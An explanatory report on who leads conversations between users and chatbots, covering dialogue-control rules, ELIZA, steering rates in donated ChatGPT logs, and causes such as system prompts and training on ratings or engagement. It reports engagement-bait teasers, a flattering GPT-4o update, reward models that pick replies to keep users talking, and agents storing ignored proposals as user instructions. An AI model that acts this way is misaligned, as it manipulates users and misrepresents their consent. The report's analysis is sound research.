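# Who leads conversations with AI chatbots, and how this affects trust, reliance and dependence

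## What does it mean to lead a conversation?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and help with tasks. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Nearly all of them use a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of text. Developers then train the model further, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later stage. During part of this stage, people usually rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred. This may be one reason chatbots make so many suggestions.

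The company or developer that runs a chatbot also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users usually never see. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, the control group's system prompt included an instruction to propose next steps and, if the user seemed to be running out of things to say, to bring up a new topic. Participants would have seen the chatbot change the subject, but not the instruction to do so.

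Either the user or the chatbot can lead a conversation. The one leading, or in "control of the conversation", is the one whose purpose the conversation is serving at that point. Initiative is narrower, and means introducing a topic, question or proposal that the other did not ask for. For example, a chatbot shows initiative if it answers a question about train times and then offers to find a hotel, but it keeps the lead after that offer only if the user wants to talk about hotels.

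### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is the belief that the chatbot is competent and means well. Research on automation usually starts from Lee and See's definition, which *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) gives as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives good medical advice trusts it, even if they never ask it anything. Reliance is acting on what the chatbot says, such as taking the dose it recommends. It becomes overreliance when the chatbot is wrong, or when the person should have made the judgement themselves. Dependence is finding it hard to do without the chatbot. It can be practical, like that of an employee who can no longer start a report unaided, or emotional, like that of someone who cannot settle at night without talking to a companion chatbot.

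Trust and reliance often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who thought AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. They consulted human experts less, even though they trusted them more. Because these findings come from interviews, they show that people sometimes rely on AI they distrust, but not how common this is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI without changing how much they trusted it. Reliance is therefore better measured by recording what people do than by asking them about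 trust.

Overreliance on factual advice is fairly easy to identify, since it means accepting advice that is wrong. Emotional support can't be wrong in the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead defines emotional overreliance by how a person relies on an AI. Seeking emotional support from an AI counts as overreliance if it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the person's own judgement, but is not considered a problem in itself. The study covered 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding role-play. Behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of them and observable harm in 10.5%, though transcripts don't show harm that happens outside the chat.

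Researchers disagree about where dependence begins. The LLM-D12 questionnaire measures how far people agree with twelve statements, six about practical dependence and six about emotional dependence. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, tested a Turkish translation on 387 regular users and, after dropping one statement, found that the answers again fell into those two groups. Some statements describe difficulty in doing without the chatbot, such as feeling uneasy when making decisions without it. Others describe only a preference, but agreeing with them also raises the score. One example is that the chatbot is one's go-to for help with decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, uses stricter criteria. It does not count a preference for AI as dependence while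 other resources remain available and functional, nor does it count long and intense use, or affection for the chatbot, in someone who otherwise functions well. A contented heavy user could therefore score high on the questionnaire but not count as dependent in the study of conversations. This report defines dependence as difficulty in doing without the chatbot, which is closer to the study's stricter standard.

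### Mixed initiative and the control rules

When people talk to each other, they usually take turns leading. Each person responds to the other but also volunteers information and asks questions, which linguists call mixed initiative. Walker and Whittaker (1990) studied it in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* because expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the time, mostly lacked it, so users could neither take part in the reasoning nor ask the questions they wanted answered.

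Two parties can take turns in a conversation without the initiative being mixed. For example, an automated phone line that asks for a name, then a date of birth, then an account number gives the caller several turns but no initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, a paper on the design of dialogue software, describes several levels of mixed initiative. At the simplest level, a party reports something that nobody requested. A party may also open a side exchange to clear up a misunderstanding. At the most sophisticated level, the two parties negotiate over who should have the initiative.

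In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), Whittaker and Stenton devised a way to determine who leads at a given moment using only a transcript. The procedure sorts utterances into four types and assigns control based on the type. Walker and Whittaker later applied it more widely.

| Type of utterance | What belongs to it | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Statements of fact, including "yes" or "no" in answer to a question | The speaker, unless the assertion answers a question |
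| Command | Anything meant to bring about action, including indirect forms such as "What I would do if I were you is…" | The speaker |
| Question | Anything meant to draw out information, including indirect forms such as "I was wondering whether…" | The speaker, unless the question responds to a question or command |
| Prompt | Words with no content of their own, such as "yeah", "okay" or "uh-huh" | The listener |

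In each exception, the speaker is responding to a question or command, so control stays with the other person. An answer supplies what the questioner asked for, and a question that comes straight after a question or command is usually a request to clarify it ("which file do you mean?"). Whittaker and Stenton added two conventions that matter for chatbots. A paraphrase of what the other person has just said counts as a question, because it makes them confirm or deny it. When a turn (everything one party says before the other replies) contains several utterances, only the last one counts.

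Control shifts in one of three ways:

- **Abdication.** The party in control ends on a prompt ("okay, go on"), which hands the floor to the other.
- **Repetition or summary.** The party in control says again what has already come up, or sums it up, and so signals that there is nothing to add.
- **Interruption.** The other party takes control without any such signal. Nobody need talk over anybody.

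Whittaker and Stenton developed the rules using recordings of four telephone calls in which an expert helped a client with a software problem. One speaker kept control for about eight turns at a time. Of the 56 shifts in control, 21 came through abdication, 15 through repetition or summary and 20 through interruption. Since the other party could have taken control at any moment but mostly waited for a signal, Walker and Whittaker concluded that whoever is in control has it because the other allows it.

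Later writers have not always distinguished the lead from initiative. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021), which treats the 1988 study as the earliest investigation of the subject, defines initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue. This definition is convenient for counting but awkward for describing the ordinary case in which one person makes a proposal and the other ignores it.

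### When experts lead and when they do not

Walker and Whittaker applied the rules to 24 dialogues, with 1,862 turns in total. Ten were calls to a radio programme on personal finance (474 turns). Four were the software support calls from 1988 (450 turns). In the other ten, an instructor guided an apprentice through assembling a plastic water pump, five by telephone (714 turns) and five by keyboard (224 turns).

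| | Financial advice | Software support | Pump, by telephone | Pump, by keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the expert controlled | 60% | 51% | 91% | 91% |
| Shifts by abdication | 38% | 38% | 45% | 28% |
| Shifts by repetition or summary | 23% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| Shifts by interruption | 38% | 36% | 48% | 67% |

So an expert giving advice shared control almost equally with the client, while an expert giving instructions kept nearly all of it. Walker and Whittaker explain the gap by what each party knows. The radio adviser knows about tax and pensions, but only the caller knows the caller's income and circumstances, and they need both to make a plan. The caller therefore has to lead for a while to supply those facts. In the pump sessions, both people believe from the start that the instructor knows everything relevant. The apprentice takes control mainly when the work stalls or a part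 will not fit, which is when the apprentice knows something the instructor does not. The pattern of interruptions supports this explanation. An instructor who expects no contribution leaves no openings for one, so the apprentice has to interrupt. Apprentices made 73% of the interruptions in the pump sessions, whereas clients made only 29% of those in the advice calls.

In the support calls, control also shifted to whoever had the relevant knowledge. Whittaker and Stenton found that one change of topic divided each call in two. Before the change, the clients were describing their problem and controlled 66 turns, while the experts controlled 27. After it, the experts by then had the facts and controlled 72 turns, while the clients controlled 30.

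The explanation is persuasive, but the study does not settle it. It covered only 24 dialogues, and Whittaker and Stenton had developed the rules from four of them. The pump sessions also differed from the advice calls in more than what each person knew, because the apprentice was there to carry out the instructor's orders. A better test would keep the task the same and vary what each person knew.

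### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much protein to eat. The chatbot answers and offers to draw up a meal plan. The user says "yes". The chatbot gives the plan and asks about allergies, and the user says "nuts".

The opening question gives the user control, and the user keeps it while the chatbot answers, because an answer leaves control with whoever asked the question. The chatbot takes control when it makes its offer, which is a new question that the user didn't invite. Under the rules, this counts as an interruption, however polite, because the user had given no sign of being finished. The chatbot keeps control when the user answers "yes" to the offer. It also controls the plan, which doesn't answer a question, the question about allergies, and the user's reply, "nuts". By the rules, the chatbot controls five of the seven utterances.

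The count depends on how the "yes" is read. It could equally mean "yes, do that", which would make it a command. The user would then control that utterance, and the chatbot's share would fall to four of seven. The plan would still count for the chatbot, even though the user ordered it, because under the rules an assertion gives its speaker control unless it answers a question. Yet the reason for that exception, that a reply someone else drew out does not direct the conversation, applies just as well to a reply someone ordered. If the exception is extended to commands, the chatbot controls three utterances and the user four, so the majority shifts to the user even though the words are the same.

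Counting by turns changes the figure again. Only the last utterance in a turn counts, so the chatbot controls the turn containing its first message, an answer followed by an offer. Without the offer, that turn would have counted as controlled by the user. By this count, the chatbot controls four turns of five (three, if "yes" is a command). This matters because such offers are common. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found steering, an attempt by the chatbot to set what comes next, in more than two-fifths of the turns it examined from real use.

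This doesn't mean the chatbot did anything wrong. The exchange is more like the radio calls than the pump sessions, because the chatbot has the nutritional knowledge and only the user knows about the nuts. A careful dietitian would also ask about allergies, preferably before writing the plan. Under the rules, a question at that point would not take control, because it would come straight after the user's command and clarify it.

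### ELIZA, which asked questions and wanted nothing

The rules assume that people ask questions for a reason, but ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot, had no reasons for its questions. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent a chatbot.

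*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned the user's sentence for keywords, took the sentence apart with a template attached to the keyword, and put the pieces back together with another template. It could turn "I am" followed by some words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. Weizenbaum ranked the keywords, putting "everybody" above "I", for example, because he thought a person who complains about everybody usually has somebody in mind, and he wanted the program to ask who. If the program found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Each kind of conversation had its own script, a list of keywords and templates. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's own words back.

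Weizenbaum printed a sample conversation with fifteen messages from each side, beginning with the user's remark that men are all alike. It is a fair record of what ELIZA did. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running the recovered code on a restored version of its original operating system. With a corrected copy of the published script, the program reproduced the conversation except in two places.

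Eleven of ELIZA's fifteen messages are plain questions. Two echo the user's words, which the rules also count as questions, one is an instruction to say more about the family, and one is an expression of sympathy. The user controls the opening remark, the reply to the expression of sympathy and, on a strict reading, the reply to the instruction. ELIZA controls the other 27 of the 30 turns, or 90%, about the same share as the pump instructors. If the user is also counted as controlling three replies that do not really answer ELIZA's questions, ELIZA's share drops to 80%, which is still high for a program with nothing to teach and no plan to carry out.

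ELIZA's most commanding moment comes last, when the user types only "Bullies" and it asks whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend having made them come to talk. A simple rule produced this question, which would sound like an insight held in reserve if a therapist asked it. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in the user's sentence, the program stored a reworded copy. It printed one of these copies later if a message without keywords, such as "Bullies", arrived at the right point in a count.

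If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question is leading somewhere, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption, which makes the question appear purposeful, comes from the patient. He chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which a participant can therefore pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

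ELIZA seems to show a limit of the rules rather than refute them. Walker and Whittaker held that a stretch of conversation must serve the purpose of whoever controls it, and ELIZA had no purpose. The rules seem to identify the form of leading, which is who draws words out of whom. Between people, that form is decent evidence of purpose, but with a program it is much weaker evidence. A modern chatbot may end with a question because the system prompt tells it to, because the question helps with what the user is trying to do, or merely out of a habit left over from training, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

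### Turn, topic, purpose and exit

A speaker can lead turn after turn without choosing the topic. Whittaker and Stenton asked five judges to mark which shifts of control in the support calls also changed the subject. Ninety per cent of the interruptions did not, and when the subject did change, the person in control had usually signalled first that they were ready to move on. Still, the two kinds of lead tend to occur together. In 19 of 21 topics, the person who raised the topic also controlled more of its turns. ELIZA is an extreme exception, since it controlled nearly every turn while the user brought up the boyfriend, the mother, the father and the bullies.

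The 1988 rules also give a speaker the same kind of control whether they are leading the discussion or directing what the other person will do. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) separates the two, using the example of a student who wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement and asks who teaches it. If the adviser simply names the teacher, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser objects that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes the dialogue initiative, which is the lead in deciding what the two of them are talking about. If the adviser goes on to recommend a different course and suggests sitting in on the original one as a listener, the adviser also takes the task initiative and is now directing what the student will do.

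Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled every turn in a set of dialogues in which a "manager" and a planning "system" discussed moving railway freight. In roughly a quarter of the turns, one party led the conversation (the dialogue initiative) while the other led the task (the task initiative). In nearly all of these turns, the system steered the discussion of a plan that remained the manager's. Task initiative was hard to judge, however. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, three coders scored 0.69 for dialogue initiative but only 0.57 for task initiative, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown reply that this measure is unreliable when one answer is much more common than the other, and the manager held the task initiative in 96% of turns. Still, users may care most about whose plan it is, which is harder to judge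 from a transcript than who is leading the conversation.

In the protein example, the chatbot tries to take the task initiative by offering a meal plan. If it had instead warned that high-protein diets do not suit everyone, it would have been trying to take the dialogue initiative alone. The plan helps a user who meant to change their diet get there sooner, but it draws a user who only wanted a number to settle an argument into planning a week's dinners. The transcript would be identical in both cases, so it would not show whether the plan served the user.

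Deciding when a conversation starts and stops is a separate kind of control. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied a human-like chatbot that could open a conversation itself, for instance by asking how a meeting went. The paper describes control as passing back and forth with each turn, while the person keeps the final say over when the chat begins and ends. Even if the chatbot sends the first message, there is no conversation until the person answers. But a user can be free to leave at any point, as ELIZA's users were, without having led any of the conversation. Someone who depends on the chatbot will also find this control hard to use.

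## How often do chatbots steer, and how often do users follow?

*Bowling with ChatGPT* provides the fullest count of steering in everyday use. Its researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so the users requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them to the study. The collection, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026, where a turn is one message from the user and one from ChatGPT. The analysis stops at October 2025 because too few donors were active after that.

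Most other studies of chat logs use WildChat, a collection from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. These users knew as they typed that others might read their messages. The donors to InVivoGPT had presumably written most of their messages before they heard of the study, so their messages should be closer to what people type when they think nobody else will read it.

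### How the study counted steering

The researchers counted a chatbot's message as steering if it ended with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They counted the user as following if the user accepted the proposed follow-up or supplied the information. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify each message and the user's reply by whether the user had followed, with a "neutral" label for messages that didn't try to steer.

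To check the labels, two researchers labelled 262 exchanges themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o gave the same label as the humans 75% of the time, but a labeller that always answered "no attempt" would probably have been right more than half the time. People did the task fairly well, and GPT-4o did noticeably worse. The human labellers' agreement with each other was 0.83 on a measure that subtracts agreement by chance, which with these labels works out at about 90% raw agreement. The paper treats the 0.83 as close to GPT-4o's 75% and infers that people found the task almost as hard, but the two figures are on different scales.

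Some of the errors may come from the "neutral" label. In the kind of language test the study borrowed, "neutral" normally means that a text neither supports nor contradicts the statement. That also describes a user who ignores an offer and asks about something else, so GPT-4o may have counted some ignored offers as "no attempt". If it did, ChatGPT steered more often than the figures suggest, and users followed a smaller share of its attempts.

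The definition is also too broad, because it counts some questions as steering even when the control rules leave the user in control, such as when a chatbot asks which language the user wants a translation in. But it misses cases where the chatbot sets what comes next by going ahead without asking. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages. An unrequested meal plan changes the subject at least as much as an offer of one, but it would count as steering only if a question followed it.

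### How often users followed

GPT-4o classified 18.3% of exchanges as containing steering that the user followed, 24.6% as containing steering that the user did not follow, and 57.1% as containing no attempt to steer. Users therefore followed ChatGPT's steering about 43% of the time.

The true rate is probably lower, because the study could only judge an offer if the user replied. It missed users who turned down an offer by ignoring it and closing the window. InVivoGPT has about six exchanges per conversation, so roughly one in six ChatGPT messages is the last. If those final messages contained offers as often as the rest, users accepted closer to 35% of all offers.

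The study also used GPT-4o to classify how the user was treating ChatGPT at each point, whether as an assistant that carries out instructions, an adviser with expertise, or a companion. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of adviser conversations. In another 30.1% of assistant conversations and 55.6% of adviser conversations, ChatGPT tried to steer but the user never followed. In total, ChatGPT tried to steer in about 81% of adviser conversations, and users followed in fewer than a third of those. It tried in about 65% of assistant conversations, and users followed in more than half of those. This may be because an assistant often can't do the job without an answer from the user. A user who wants an email drafted has to say who it is for, but a user who wanted to know whether a rash is serious may not need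 a skincare routine.

The paper takes the high figure for companion conversations as a sign that people are more willing to follow suggestions in personal or emotional conversations. That may be right, but 43.3% of companion conversations were role-play, while 24.3% were about mental health. When a chatbot running an adventure story asks what the hero does next, answering is part of the game. The share of donors who used ChatGPT as a companion in a given month also rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, so many companion conversations date from the period when ChatGPT was steering most. A fairer comparison would leave out role-play and compare conversations from the same months.

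Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations in which they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40% of those in which they only declined. Steering must sometimes draw out personal information, but part of this gap comes from how following is defined. Supplying information that the chatbot asked for counts as following, so a user who answers a question about their age follows and discloses in the same message. A better test would be whether people who had just accepted a suggestion went on to reveal things that ChatGPT had not asked about.

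### The rise after GPT-4o

Before GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards, the share rose to almost 50%. The paper's introduction applies these percentages to conversations, but its results section cites them while discussing a chart of exchanges. They probably refer to conversations, because the paper also reports that most exchanges were labelled "neutral" throughout, meaning they contained no attempt to steer. The remaining exchanges, fewer than half, include those where users declined a suggestion, so users can hardly have followed one in almost half of all exchanges.

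However, counting by conversation makes longer conversations more likely to be counted as "followed", because a single followed suggestion is enough, even if the user turned down ten others. Suppose every exchange has the same 18.3% chance of containing a followed suggestion, whatever came before. The chance that a conversation of *n* exchanges contains at least one is then 1 − (1 − 0.183)ⁿ. This is 18% for one exchange, 64% for five and 87% for ten, even though the chatbot and the user behave the same way regardless of length.

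Longer conversations probably don't explain the whole rise. By the same arithmetic, they would have had to become about six times as long to take the share from 11% to 50%, which seems implausible. The average share of exchanges in which users followed a suggestion also rose after GPT-4o arrived, and that measure doesn't have the same bias. Still, the paper's word "quadrupling" probably overstates how much any given exchange changed.

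It is harder to say that GPT-4o caused the increase, because the mix of conversations also changed. Programming's share halved between GPT-3.5, an earlier model, and GPT-4o, while role-play's share nearly tripled. The donors also started using ChatGPT at different times, and those who started later may differ from early adopters. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through 2024 and found that users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers had different habits.

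But if individuals' habits are so stable, a sharp change in the conversations of the same few hundred people probably started with the chatbot. InVivoGPT shows a similar pattern in human-like language. Donors used language that treated ChatGPT like a person in 20% to 30% of exchanges throughout, while ChatGPT's own human-like language, such as saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024.

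### Does steering make conversations longer?

The researchers found that conversations with steering grew longer, especially after GPT-4o, and suggest that successful steering encourages deeper conversations. The arithmetic above undermines this explanation, because longer conversations would contain more followed suggestions even if steering had no effect on length.

A better approach is to start from individual messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) estimated how many messages followed each one, adjusting for its position in the conversation. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After one in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Researchers could likewise compare how long conversations continue after a closing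 offer and after a plain answer. Even then, users who are already absorbed may both receive more offers and keep writing regardless. Only a company that switched the offers on and off at random could properly separate the effect of the offers from the effect of the user's absorption.

### Do other logs agree?

Shaikh and colleagues' findings seem at first to contradict InVivoGPT, because they suggest that chatbots rarely take the initiative. In WildChat and Bing Chat, chatbots asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, and users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as chatbots did.

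Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted and when its conversations took place. Shaikh and colleagues' March 2025 paper used logs of earlier models, and it may not have counted a stock ending such as "let me know if you'd like an example" as a follow-up question. Their 2% figure also helps with a weakness of InVivoGPT, because if chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions, such questions can't account for much of the steering that GPT-4o identified, at least in the earlier years. The figure isn't unusually low, since a human playing the assistant in a third set of conversations also asked for clarification in 2% of messages, although those tasks were more tightly defined.

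*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower definition. It counted messages in which the chatbot proposed how it would itself proceed, and left out advice for the user to act on. Among 9,410 chatbot messages in WildChat that received a reply, it found 395 such proposals, or about 4%, roughly a tenth of the rate in InVivoGPT. The method may have missed some because a second model had to confirm each proposal, but most of the gap must come from differences in definition and sample.

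| What the user did | Share of 395 proposals |
|---|---|
| Went along with it without saying so | 41.3% |
| Ignored it | 24.3% |
| Changed it | 21.5% |
| Agreed explicitly | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 3.5% |
| Agreed within limits | 2.0% |

Users accepted about 51% of the proposals in some form, close to the 43% in InVivoGPT. If changing a proposal also counts as following it, the figure rises to 72%. Users rejected only 14 proposals outright and explicitly agreed to only 37, including eight that they accepted within limits. Mostly they just carried on, so researchers working from logs have to infer consent from what users did next.

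Chatbots with a memory may have to make the same inference, and Chen and colleagues found that they do it badly. The researchers gave two AI agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis, invented histories in which the user had ignored some of the assistant's proposals. When the agents stored one of these proposals, they recorded it as a confirmed fact or an established arrangement 86% to 100% of the time. An agent could therefore later treat a suggestion the user ignored as the user's own instruction.

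Users can also ignore a chatbot built to lead. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes PITCH, a chatbot that started two check-ins a day for 14 days about users' plans and progress. In an average conversation, users ignored what PITCH had said in 24.0% of their messages and complied with a suggestion in 8.6%. In about 40%, they set out plans or reported on progress, which was the purpose of the check-ins.

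Users also make new requests without waiting for suggestions. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of user messages in real multi-turn conversations were new requests that made sense without the chatbot's earlier messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that new requests after the first made up 40.4% of all user messages in WildChat. But it has no category for accepting an offer, so some of those requests may have been the chatbot's idea. The 36.4% figure is safer because it excludes replies like a bare "yes, please", which don't make sense on their own. It is about twice the share of exchanges in which InVivoGPT's donors followed a suggestion, which suggests that users still come up with most new requests themselves.

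### Heavy users and older models

InVivoGPT's donors are not typical ChatGPT users. To take part, they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and they averaged about 2,750 messages each over roughly two years. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* cites OpenAI data showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. WildChat has a similar problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resembled the most active Copilot users, who wrote more messages per conversation and brought more complex and professional tasks from the beginning. Heavy users might follow more suggestions because they like the chatbot, or fewer because they have learned to skip the last line of its replies, and we can't tell which from these logs.

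Two other datasets may give better evidence. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which 767 people donated their ChatGPT histories in winter 2026. Participants needed only a month-old account and weekly use, though they too came from Prolific. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes other companies' chatbots, with 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had shared publicly up to October 2025. Applying one definition of steering to all five would show whether ChatGPT differs from the others, although people probably share their more striking conversations.

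ChatGPT has changed since the period InVivoGPT's figures cover. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). By then the closing offers had become a joke among users. MediaCat quotes one in which ChatGPT offered to reveal "the one life changing hack you might have missed". In March, OpenAI announced an update to another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "If you want…" as an example. Only a count of conversations from after the update could show whether ChatGPT now steers users less or just words its offers more politely.

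## Why do chatbots take the lead?

When ChatGPT ends an answer about raking leaves by offering a trick most people miss, it may be following OpenAI's instructions. The offer may also result from training, either because people rated such endings highly or because these endings kept users writing. In some products, a separate model also writes questions for the user to tap. The cause is rarely clear from the wording, but tests and company papers provide enough evidence to distinguish some of the causes.

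### Instructions in the system prompt

One sentence in the system prompt can change how a chatbot ends every answer. Willison (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing the current and earlier prompts for its Claude apps. Much of what outsiders know about Google's and OpenAI's prompts comes from users who got a chatbot to repeat its instructions, which it can get wrong or make up.

In a copy of a Gemini system prompt that a user posted in *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* (2026), Google instructs the model to end with a next step. By contrast, the prompt that users attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, in a copy dated August 2025 in Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, forbids closing offers and bans seven phrases, including "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". Dataconomy (2025) reports that some users of the forum Hacker News suspected this prompt was a decoy. If it is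 real, OpenAI was probably trying to suppress a habit the model already had, since there is little point in banning phrases a model never uses.

The ban doesn't seem to have worked for long, if it worked at all. Seven weeks later, Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) described an experiment by Lila Shroff of the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering her headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. She may have used a different model, or OpenAI may have changed the prompt by then.

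Anthropic asks for restraint too. In *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), the version dated 9 November, for an older model that remains available, limits Claude to one question per reply and asks it to attempt an ambiguous request before seeking clarification. If a minor detail is missing, Claude should choose the most likely reading, proceed, and mention the assumption at the end. Anthropic explains that people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not an interview first". According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a comparison of prompt versions, Anthropic also told that model in April 2026 not to try to draw out another message once a user is ready to stop.

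A chatbot that acts on a guess is still deciding what comes next, and the user can correct the guess only if they read far enough to find it.

The best evidence that a prompt can change how answers end comes from March 2026, when ChatGPT users were complaining about teasers at the end of answers. MediaCat quotes one about a "very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts", a kind of haircut. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* (2026) describes an attempt to find the cause. Without giving GPT-5 models a system prompt, the tester asked them how to rake a yard, a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained a teaser. The tester also found none in 864 answers that eight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models gave to more varied questions, although an AI judge had flagged three and the tester overruled it.

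On the website, the question about raking still produced a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. Several models also seemed to start and stop using teasers at about the same time, which is easier to explain if OpenAI changed a prompt they shared than if each model learned the habit in training. The timing is uncertain because the tester worked it out partly from when people began complaining on Twitter. OpenAI's release note, as quoted by the news site Particle.news, describes the fix as an update to one model, which could mean new instructions or new training.

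### Training on human ratings

The same test counted how often each model offered to do extra work the user had not requested. These ordinary offers persisted without a system prompt, although the teasers disappeared.

| Model, with no system prompt | Answers | Share with an unrequested offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 chat | 126 | 19.0% |
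| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |

Since no prompt explains these offers, they must come mostly from training. Google and OpenAI may have been using their prompts to correct what training had produced. Google's models made the fewest offers in the table, and Google reportedly asks for a next step in its prompt. Two of OpenAI's models made the most, and OpenAI reportedly banned closing offers, though in the prompt for an earlier model.

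Human ratings could produce a habit of making offers even if raters liked offers only slightly. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, raters choose the one with an offer 55% of the time. In the usual method, a reward model (a second model that learns to predict people's choices) would then score the answer with the offer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of an offer by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how strongly the model is held to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that made offers in 10% of its answers would make them in about 45% after training. Real training is messier, and this example doesn't show that raters do prefer offers.

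Developers have let ratings decide how a chatbot opens a conversation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022) describes a chatbot for casual conversation that at first chose its opening question at random. Conversations that opened with a question about food, such as what to cook at home, had an average rating of 3.49, against 3.43 for the rest. The developers then made every conversation open with food, though with about 1,400 conversations in each group, a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. They also found a larger gap, 3.64 against 3.49, when the part of the program that discussed food handled the second turn, but that may partly reflect which users were happy to talk about food.

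Users' ratings have also affected ChatGPT. In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it. Fortune magazine thought the likely cause was optimising for engagement. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other safeguards. Those ratings record whether users liked an answer, not how long they stayed, so OpenAI's account implies that the cause was training on ratings rather than training for engagement.

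### Training for engagement

Chai Research trained its chatbots directly for engagement and published its method. It runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that engagement was the most important property of a social chatbot, and that developers could measure it more cheaply from users' behaviour than by paying raters.

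They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a message from the chatbot, and labelled that message engaging if the user kept writing and not engaging if the user soon left. They trained a reward model to predict the label. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message from the user, who saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

Choosing replies that keep users talking could lead a chatbot to ask questions even if nobody told it to. If a user says they are tired after work, one draft reply might wish them a good rest and another might ask what happened. The question is more likely to get an answer, so it would probably be chosen. This is an inference, because Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they came back, but not what the chosen replies had in common.

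A 30-day test compared three versions of the reward model, each given to a separate group of new users, with a chatbot that had no reward model, given to another group. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both.

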